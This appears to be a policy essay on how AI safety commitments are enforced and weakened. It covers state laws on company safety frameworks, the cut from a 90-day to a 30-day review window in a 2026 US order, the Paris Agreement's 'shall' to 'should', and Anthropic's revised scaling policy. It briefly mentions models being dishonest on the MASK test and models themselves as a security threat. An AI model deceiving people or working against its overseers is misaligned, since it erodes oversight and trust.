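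It also remains legally unclear what would count as a violation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the research organisation SaferAI. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the company's safeguards were inappropriate, and the company's own experts would probably testify that they were fine.

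New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* repeats much of California's wording, but it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, rather than just how it "approaches" it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones.

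New York has also created a specialised regulator within the state's Department of Financial Services. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this new office will have the power to make rules. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a required disclosure statement, and must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The fine is small, but the list will let anyone check whether a company has filed.

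The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice. According to Zhu, the code requires signatories to send the European AI Office each update to their framework within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, so the regulator does not have to find the updates itself. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

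Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. The audits are a way to detect broken promises, a task California and New York leave largely to their own officials and to company employees.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, an older federal law that applies to any company's promises, bans deceptive practices. The commission has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A first case usually ends in an order about future conduct, and the large penalties come if the company breaks that order. Facebook, for example, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of a 2012 order. A safety framework is harder to enforce this way than a privacy policy. The commission would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, and a company that says it "aims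 to" run a test has said little that could turn out to be false.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that on 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". New York's governor approved the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later. California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

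### Auditors, employees and customers

California and New York both considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea. An earlier draft of California's Senate Bill 53, analysed by the State Assembly, would have required yearly compliance audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's bill also started with an audit requirement that was later removed. The White House Accord's promise to hire auditors partly fills the gap, but it is not legally binding.

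Employees are often the only people who could know about a breach. California bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a serious danger, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

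The whistleblower protections in California's new act cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The new act also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from their bill.

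Boards matter because they can overrule an executive who wants to launch. In California, a large developer must share internal reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in a report. This makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance later. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets shareholders sue directors who knowingly ignore signs of serious lawbreaking. Directors also need someone to check what executives tell them, but Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve company frameworks they assessed at zero for internal audit.

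A large customer can write a published promise into a contract and then sue or leave if the company breaks it. The US government has the money to do this. Patell and Guest cite Defense Department awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, so losing a contract would be far more serious than a $1 million fine. But the department's dispute with Anthropic, described earlier, shows that a customer may use the same power to get fewer restrictions.

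Reputation among staff is harder to assess. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring. AI researchers with rare skills can move to a competitor, so companies have reason to avoid their disapproval. But these researchers may also own shares in the company, which gain value when a broken promise speeds up a profitable launch. Patell and Guest raise a similar doubt about voters, who may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival when their own country benefits.

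### The incentive to write weaker words

Fining a company for breaking its own framework rewards vaguer wording, which is the opposite of what legislators want. A company that promises 20 days of testing risks a penalty if it stops on day 19, while one that promises "appropriate testing" risks almost nothing.

There is some evidence that companies are adjusting their wording to fit the law. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to "at least every twelve months", explaining in its changelog that it was aligning with "regulatory obligations". California and the European code both require a review at least yearly, so Microsoft seems to have treated the legal minimum as a reason to do less than it had promised voluntarily.

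xAI's case is more ambiguous. Its December 2025 framework would accept a model for deployment only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 the company replaced this number with a general promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria". "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, so the company may have been writing with European regulators in mind, but xAI published no explanation of the change. The old threshold was also a poor safeguard, since a model could lie 49 percent of the time and pass.

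Anthropic published the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate legal document, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's act took effect, and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. A company in this position could keep its ambitious promises in the voluntary document and expose only the modest ones to penalties. Whether this works depends on the act's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risk. Anthropic could argue that only the compliance document is its framework under the act, while the Attorney General could answer that the voluntary policy fits the definition too. Even if Anthropic won that argument, the ban on misleading statements would still cover what it says about the voluntary policy.

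The separate compliance document also contains some stronger commitments. In it, Anthropic promises a changelog in addition to the justification that California requires. When Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in February 2026, it moved its security-audit commitments into the compliance document, where they may be easier to enforce. But readers would have had trouble tracking the move, because Anthropic didn't mention it in its account of the revision and has since removed the first three versions of the compliance document from the website that hosts it.

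The overall figures don't show frameworks weakening faster once the law applied. Of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 78 percent loosened or removed something in revisions before 1 January 2026, and 72 percent did so afterwards. The duty to justify changes didn't visibly reduce the share that went unannounced either. There were only a few revisions in each period, and companies knew from September 2025 what the act required, so some could have adjusted early. The figures therefore can't rule out the perverse effect, but they do show that companies were already loosening their frameworks before California could fine them for a breach.

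Legislators can set minimum content for safety frameworks. California lists ten topics that every framework must cover, including thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights, so a company can't avoid legal risk by leaving a topic out. It can still give a weak answer on each topic. The act requires thresholds, for example, but doesn't specify where to set them. New York requires companies to write "in detail" and the European code requires measurable risk tiers, which leaves less room for vague drafting.

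Two New York State Senate bills would go further. One, introduced by Senator Gounardes, would require the new state office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The other would require each large developer to hire a verifier every year to report whether the developer had complied with its framework, and where the framework was not clear or detailed enough to tell. I find the second idea especially promising because companies would get bad reports for vagueness that now protects them.

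### Why governments choose non-binding form

Governments often deliberately make international promises that are not legally binding. Bradley and colleagues interviewed American officials about why, and the attraction they mentioned most often was flexibility. The executive branch maintains that it can make a non-binding agreement on almost any topic without asking Congress, whereas a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. John Kerry, then Secretary of State, told Congress in 2015 that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

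Agencies also find the paperwork easier for non-binding agreements. An official at the Federal Trade Commission said that State Department lawyers reviewing a non-binding draft might just email back a suggestion to change "shall" to "intend to". An official at the Environmental Protection Agency preferred non-binding texts because Congress might cut the funding for whatever the agency had promised. Sometimes the foreign agency insists on a non-binding text, since many can't sign a binding one without higher approval, which may take years.

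A non-binding agreement is less credible than a binding one because it is easier to leave and no court will enforce it. A binding agreement that goes through a legislature also shows the other side how much domestic support it has. When President George W. Bush proposed a non-binding deal on reducing nuclear weapons, President Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure of the American commitment.

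Even so, non-binding agreements can change what governments do. The Obama administration insisted that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the emissions targets in the Paris climate agreement not be legally binding. It then used its existing powers under laws passed by Congress to waive sanctions on Iran and write new climate regulations. These steps changed domestic law, though the next president withdrew from both agreements. The Helsinki Final Act, also non-binding, lasted longer. Dissident groups in the Soviet bloc rallied around it, and many people believe it helped bring about the fall of the Soviet Union.

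Reciprocity can also hold a non-binding agreement together. President Biden said that if American troops had stayed in Afghanistan past the withdrawal deadline, the Taliban would probably have attacked them. Parties whose interests already match may need no enforcement. Two governments that want to compare AI test results both gain from using the same format, so a non-binding text should be enough. A promise not to use a dangerous capability is different, because each government may gain by breaking it in secret.

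Secrecy is another problem. Since September 2023, American law has required the executive branch to report some important non-binding agreements to Congress and publish them. It exempts agreements made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so the public may never see an understanding between two militaries about AI.

Precise figures and support from a legislature can make up for some of a promise's missing legal force. Soldatenko (2024), in *The U.S.-Ukraine Security Agreement Is What the Parties Will Make of It*, compares two American promises of military support. The 2016 memorandum with Israel is non-binding but gives exact amounts of aid for ten years. The 2024 agreement with Ukraine is partly binding but gives no amounts, and after a future attack it requires the two sides to meet, within 24 hours where possible, and discuss what to do. Either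 side can leave with six months' notice. American support for Israel also rests on a standard, a military advantage over neighbouring forces, that administrations applied informally for years before Congress wrote it into law in 2008. Congress gave the Ukraine agreement no such backing, and Soldatenko argues that doing so would have made the American promise much more credible.

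## How domestic pressure cuts guarantees from government texts

Congress could have strengthened the Ukraine agreement after it was signed, but legislatures, agencies and industries more often influence an agreement before the signing, by letting negotiators know what they won't accept. The negotiators then cut the guarantee, and the public may never learn that it was in the draft.

### Negotiating at two tables

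Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this situation a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers at another. Putnam calls the bargaining between negotiators Level I and each side's internal decision on whether to accept the result Level II. The Level II decision can be a formal vote, like the US Senate's vote on a treaty, or it can be informal. For example, trade unions can in effect reject an austerity plan that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund by refusing to cooperate with it.

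Domestic politics can also add promises to a text. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national output, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Putnam found that in each country a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was too weak to get it without the support the summit provided.

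A side's win-set is the set of agreements that its backers would choose over no deal. They must accept or reject the whole text, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other side. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government's security agencies will support a scheme for reviewing new AI models only if they get each model at least 21 days before release, because they can't test it properly in less time. Suppose also that industry can get the president to drop any scheme with a window longer than 30 days. A draft with a 90-day window would satisfy the agencies, but industry would get it dropped. The table shows how the outcome changes if either side's limit moves.

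| Situation (all numbers invented) | Agencies accept | Industry accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21 days or more | 30 days or less | 21 to 30 days |
| Agencies find that testing takes longer | 45 days or more | 30 days or less | None |
| Industry convinces the president that its limit is lower | 21 days or more | 24 days or less | 21 to 24 days |

The last row shows why a negotiator may want a small win-set. Putnam notes that during the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A negotiator who is visibly constrained at home gets more concessions but runs a greater risk of getting no deal.

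So the final number is also weak evidence of what the parties would have accepted. The text will set 30 days whether that was industry's real limit or industry could have accepted 60 but convinced everyone otherwise. Agencies can bluff too, by asking for 90 days because they expect to be bargained down to 30.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in much of the world's software. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives. The Trump administration then began drafting an order that would let the government examine such models before release.

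The largest cut may have come early. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an unsigned early draft would have made the review mandatory. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) says some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", which suggests a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. By 8 May, however, unnamed people were telling reporters that the order would not require government approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). If the accounts of the early draft and the later order are both right, the government dropped mandatory review about two weeks before the public argument started.

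The White House scheduled a signing ceremony for Thursday 21 May and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He also worried that the order "could have been a blocker" (The Washington Times, 2026).

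Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. On 2 June Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs very little from the draft. An analysis by a lobbying firm, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies two notable differences. The period for which a developer could give the government early access fell from "up to 90 days" to "up to 30 days", and the Secretary of Commerce gained a formal place in the consultations.

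The scheme was already voluntary in the May draft. The leaked draft also has, word for word, the clause that Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) lists as a ban on licensing in the new version. The clause is weaker than a ban. It prevents anyone from reading that section of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but leaves the government's powers under other laws untouched. In the weeks after the signing, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

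Even the 90-day window guaranteed less than it seems to. Both versions tell agencies to design a framework under which developers "would be able to" provide access, so only the agencies have a duty. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that gave the government a single day of access would fit either text. The period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Several news reports wrongly implied that it ends at public release. How much testing would be lost under the shorter window depends on how long developers would actually have waited.

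### Who caused the cut

Companies took part at both of Putnam's tables, as the government's counterparts in the scheme and as a domestic group with access to the president. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI supported the order while Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed parts of it. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had pushed the other way days before the planned ceremony, urging the president to make testing compulsory.

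The evidence for this story varies a lot in quality.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The window shrank from 90 days to 30 | Both texts |
| The May draft was already voluntary | The leaked text |
| Trump disliked parts of the draft | His own public remarks |
| Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg talked him out of signing | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |
| Objectors were worried about the 90-day window | Press reports |
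| An earlier draft made review compulsory | Press reports |

The leaked draft came from an unnamed source too, but the signed order matches it so closely that there is little reason to doubt it.

Accounts of the lobbying are less consistent. Gizmodo, following Politico, reports that Sacks raised industry's concerns with Trump on Wednesday night, while Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an official who said Sacks phoned on Thursday morning, "unbeknownst to anybody". Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) adds that Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier in the week that he would not oppose the scheme. Gizmodo also cites other reports with a more mundane explanation for the cancellation, which is that the top chief executives couldn't come and the companies would have sent more junior people.

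The documents show what changed, but most of the explanation comes from unnamed people. The change is consistent with industry accepting a window of 30 days but not 90. BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14, which would make 30 a compromise. But Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would become licensing, and a shorter window does little to prevent that. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to the vice president, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

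### The framework that stayed private

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which would contain most of the working rules. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the White House would not disclose the contents. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that only the participating companies would get the details.

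The order makes some secrecy unavoidable because it requires a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and for setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". But it does not classify the framework. An unnamed official conceded this, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Neither the May draft nor the signed order contains a duty to publish, so a reader comparing the two would have had no warning that the framework might not be published.

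Outsiders know the framework's contents from people who attended briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, and that it does not clearly define the last two terms. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. In September, a source described the definition to a second Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as the government telling companies "you know when you're making" a new frontier model.

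If these descriptions are accurate, the company has a lot of room to decide whether it is covered. The descriptions may be wrong, and nobody outside the process can check them.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry that companies that weren't briefed won't volunteer for a review they know little about. The coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that sharing the framework only with the largest developers would put smaller and open-source ones at a disadvantage. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts.

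De Mooy offers a practical model in American export controls, which for decades have used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. An AI framework could likewise make public the kinds of capability that trigger a review, how long the review can last and what happens when time runs out, without revealing the tests.

Some developers are using the process. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the review "productive". But neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the scheme as a "de facto" licensing system. Sacks had reportedly feared this outcome, and the order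 had included wording meant to rule it out from the start.

### One word in the Paris Agreement

The clearest precedent outside AI concerns one verb in the Paris climate agreement. On 12 December 2015, the last day of the talks, the French hosts circulated the text they expected to be final. Under Article 4.4, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets", while developing countries only "should" continue enhancing their efforts.

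American lawyers noticed the word "shall" in the draft Paris Agreement and thought it turned a national emissions target into a legal duty. The Obama administration planned to join the agreement without asking the Senate, and a binding target would have undermined its argument that the president could do so on his own authority. The administration had no realistic prospect of winning the 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty, since Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats and the party's leaders opposed its climate policy. The Senate had also voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones.

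Secretary of State John Kerry told the French that the United States could not accept the sentence. After a delay, an official read out a list of technical corrections, one of which replaced "shall" with "should". The chair declared the agreement adopted soon afterwards. The United States joined in 2016 without a Senate vote.

This is a very clear case of Putnam's mechanism. The senators never voted on the agreement, but the negotiators knew how they would have voted and wrote the text accordingly. The softer verb also applies to Germany and Japan, which had no such problem with their legislatures, because the same sentence covers all developed countries.

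The negotiators kept "shall" elsewhere in the agreement. Article 4.2 requires every country to prepare and communicate successive national targets, and other binding rules cover reporting. The United States could accept a duty to set a target and report on it, but not a legal obligation to achieve it.

The Americans said that "should" had always been the agreed word and that "shall" had been included by mistake. The hosts treated the change as a correction, so the conference did not have to reopen the whole text. Someone who compared only the last two versions would see that a guarantee had been removed, but would need the earlier drafts to judge whether the negotiators had ever agreed to it.

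### Private companies in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. An early draft from 2023 covered AI systems whether a public body or a private company was responsible for them. According to press reports during the talks, the United States, an observer, led a push to confine the treaty's main duties to the public sector. The European Union and many civil society groups resisted.

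Under the compromise in Article 3, governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The verb is still "shall", so a search for softer verbs would miss the weaker guarantee. A company that sells AI to the public may face the full set of rules in one country and much looser ones in another.

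The American position probably also had a domestic cause. Congress had passed no general law on private companies' use of AI, so the delegation had little basis for promising one. The final text is still useful to outsiders, because each government must declare which of the two routes it will take. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all signed on the first day, and it is doubtful that all three would have signed the 2023 wording.

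### Two accounts of one dialogue

Governments sometimes avoid a dispute over wording by publishing separate versions. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both sides had agreed to that term. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it, and in its statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

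The difference may be trivial, since each government could have chosen the name that suited its audience at home. Putnam observed that players tolerate some difference in rhetoric between the two tables, "but in the end either energy prices rise or they don't". Likewise, Chinese and American officials will either hold regular talks and warn each other of incidents or they won't. The next exchange was due by November, and its agenda would be better evidence of a shared commitment than either statement.

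A reader who has only the two announcements is safest counting as agreed only what appears in both. Anything that appears in only one is that government's description of the deal, which the other government can disown without breaking its word.

### Six forms of cutting

| Form | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Compulsory review, reportedly in an early draft of the US order | Number every duty in the draft and look for each one in the final text |
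| Softer verb | "Shall" became "should" in Article 4.4 | List who must act and the verb that binds them, in both versions |
| Narrower scope | The Council of Europe's looser rule for private companies | Compare the definitions and scope clauses, even where the duties match |
| Shorter period | 90 days became 30 in the US order | Compare the numbers, then check what starts and stops the clock |
| Later date | EU negotiators moved deadlines for high-risk AI systems to 2027 | Read the clauses on entry into force, and any later amending law |
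| Secrecy | The unpublished US framework | Follow every reference to another document and look for a duty to publish it |

PPC Land mentions a provisional deal of 7 May 2026, which is an example of delaying duties. A delay is easy to overlook because the duties can stay unchanged. It can also have the same effect as deleting them for models that companies replace before the new date.

Software that compares two files finds a changed number or verb in seconds but is less reliable for deletions. Drafters often move and renumber clauses, so a duty can seem deleted when it has only moved, or seem to survive when only its heading remains. Comparing the two versions duty by duty takes longer but catches both errors.

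Scope needs particular care because every duty can look unchanged while applying to far fewer systems, for example if a draft covers "AI models" and the final text covers "covered frontier models". Readers can test for this by picking a few real models and checking whether each version would cover them.

Comparing drafts cannot reveal a cut made before the first available one. The leaked May text clearly shows the loss of 60 days, but it contains no trace of the compulsory review that officials had reportedly dropped by then. A draft may also contain demands that its drafters always meant to trade away. Readers should therefore try to find out who wrote each draft, when, and how many versions came before it, and should not assume that the strictest surviving version is what the government originally intended.

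### The case for signing the weaker text

The usual defence of a weaker text is that the alternative was no text at all. Putnam quotes a congresswoman who supported a flawed tax bill in 1986 because the choice was "between this bill and the death of tax reform". The AI order may have been a similar case, since Trump refused to sign a 90-day version and signed a 30-day one twelve days later. Governments can also refuse to sign anything, as the United States and the United Kingdom did with the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit.

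Before the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that if the order were dropped, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case. In their view, even a mild, voluntary process is an improvement because it gives everyone stable rules. This is a good argument for the order they had read, but a weaker one for a framework that most companies and all outsiders can't read, because secret rules are hard to distinguish from case-by-case decisions.

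A weaker text can also reduce the risk of a broken promise. Putnam distinguishes leaders who choose to break their word from leaders who can't get their promises accepted at home. After the Bonn summit, Carter stressed that each leader had been careful "not to promise more than he can deliver". If the United States had agreed to a binding emissions target that needed 67 Senate votes, the Senate might have rejected it.

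Some cuts correct mistakes. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, testers could have had all six in the queue at once, and it was unclear whether the government had enough staff. The window also ran before the release to trusted partners, so a hospital or bank could have waited up to three months for a model that would help it find its own security weaknesses. PPC Land also reports a concern that the window might stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that do their own testing.

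Thirty days may still be too short. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026), Raul Brens Jr. notes that the government took roughly two months to coordinate its response to Mythos, and asks whether a month is long enough for institutions that already struggle to move quickly. The best length depends on how long testing and patching take, and industry's objections to 90 days provide no evidence about either.

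The last defence of a weak text is that governments can tighten it once they have some experience of it. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but two years later the Montreal Protocol required them, and governments have strengthened the protocol several times since. The signatories of the White House Accord took a smaller step of this kind in December 2026, when they set themselves a deadline for hiring auditors.

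The prospect of tightening also leads some people to fight weak texts hard. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the "fiction of 'voluntarism'" in the June order, while Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Both could be right if the order requires little now but makes it easier to impose stricter requirements later.

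To tighten a rule sensibly, governments need to know how the weak version worked. They were able to strengthen the ozone rules because scientists published their measurements and countries reported what they produced. Members of Congress are already considering bills that would require security testing and independent audits of frontier models, but the June order gives them no right to learn how many models the agencies have reviewed, how long the reviews took or what they found. De Mooy proposes annual unclassified statistics on all three. This would probably be among the easiest of the order's missing provisions to restore, because it would not delay any releases.

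## Why companies loosen their own commitments

A company can usually loosen its own safety framework with only its board's approval, whereas negotiators who cut a guarantee from a government text still have to get the other side to sign the result. Anthropic loosened its framework on 24 February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and gave up its best-known promise, to stop if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough. The company explained its reasons at length, so outsiders can test them.

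### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic opened version 2.2 with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or, if the danger was theft, delete the weights.

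A footnote in the old policy, version 2.2, already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Critics who call version 2.2 unconditional tend to miss this footnote. Anthropic now describes the old policy much as they do, saying it applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

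Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends to the whole industry. The two differ for three of its four thresholds.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its existing protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
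| Significantly help expert teams make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, with much better security |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings | Make the same argument for hostile states, for insiders up to the chief executive, and for the models themselves |

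Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of activities, while its recommendations to the industry describe results. The company writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It could therefore finish every activity in its plan, conclude that the remaining risk was high, publish that conclusion and still release the model, whereas Version 2.2 would have required it to stop.

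Two kinds of document partly fill the gap. Anthropic promises Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals create much the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with power over board seats, must also approve the report. In that case, Anthropic must also publish a comparison with its competitors and an account of what it has done to encourage regulation.

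Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmaps list goals for its safety work. The company calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals", yet some are easier to check than many firm promises. In one goal from February 2026, recorded in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed by 1 January 2027 to find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but reported on 19 October that it had met the goal on 6 October. The goal had a deadline, a standard of comparison and a published result, though Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

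### The conditions about competitors

Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what other companies do. Appendix A sets out three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
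| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those rivals' protection, and delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as highly capable if it could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress would threaten international security.

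None of this covers the situation that worries most people, a close race with at least one careless company. Suppose Anthropic has five close rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being careful. The chance that all five are careful is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. In the other two-thirds of cases, at least one rival is careless, which is enough to release Anthropic from the promise to match the rest.

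The appendix also changes what happens when the company is unsure. Under version 2.2, poor evidence about a model led to more caution. But the duties to delay in Appendix A begin only when the company has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, and the company concedes that it often won't have enough information.

A delay under the first row also tends to erode the lead that makes the delay a duty. If Anthropic is four months ahead and its rivals keep working, both the lead and the duty to wait will be gone after about four months. That could still be enough time to fix a serious problem, but if making the model safe takes a year, the duty will end before the work is done.

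These conditions began to matter in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The policy defines "highly capable" by that threshold, so half of the first condition now seems to be met or nearly met. The other half requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, which will be hard to find while several companies build models of similar strength. According to Zinner, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

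### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers them all.

Version 3.1, from 2 April, clarified a research threshold that readers had found ambiguous. The original wording, about compressing two years of AI progress into one, could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it had always meant the rate of progress, which is harder to double because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

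Anthropic also said explicitly that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. "Consider" is on the third rung of Zhu's ladder of verbs, so Anthropic can break this sentence only by refusing even to think about pausing. That makes it less of a return to the old promise than it sounds. Anthropic said as much on its policy page, where it described the change as clarifying a freedom it already had.

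Version 3.2, from 29 April, tightened the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

In version 3.3, from 26 May, the company rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The February wording covered models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams, while the new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce world-leading specialists. This made the threshold harder to meet, but the company also made it easier to meet by reducing the scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. A model that greatly helps a team of experts but can't replace its leading specialist might meet the old wording but not the new one. Readers can look for such a case in the system cards, or safety reports, for models released that summer.

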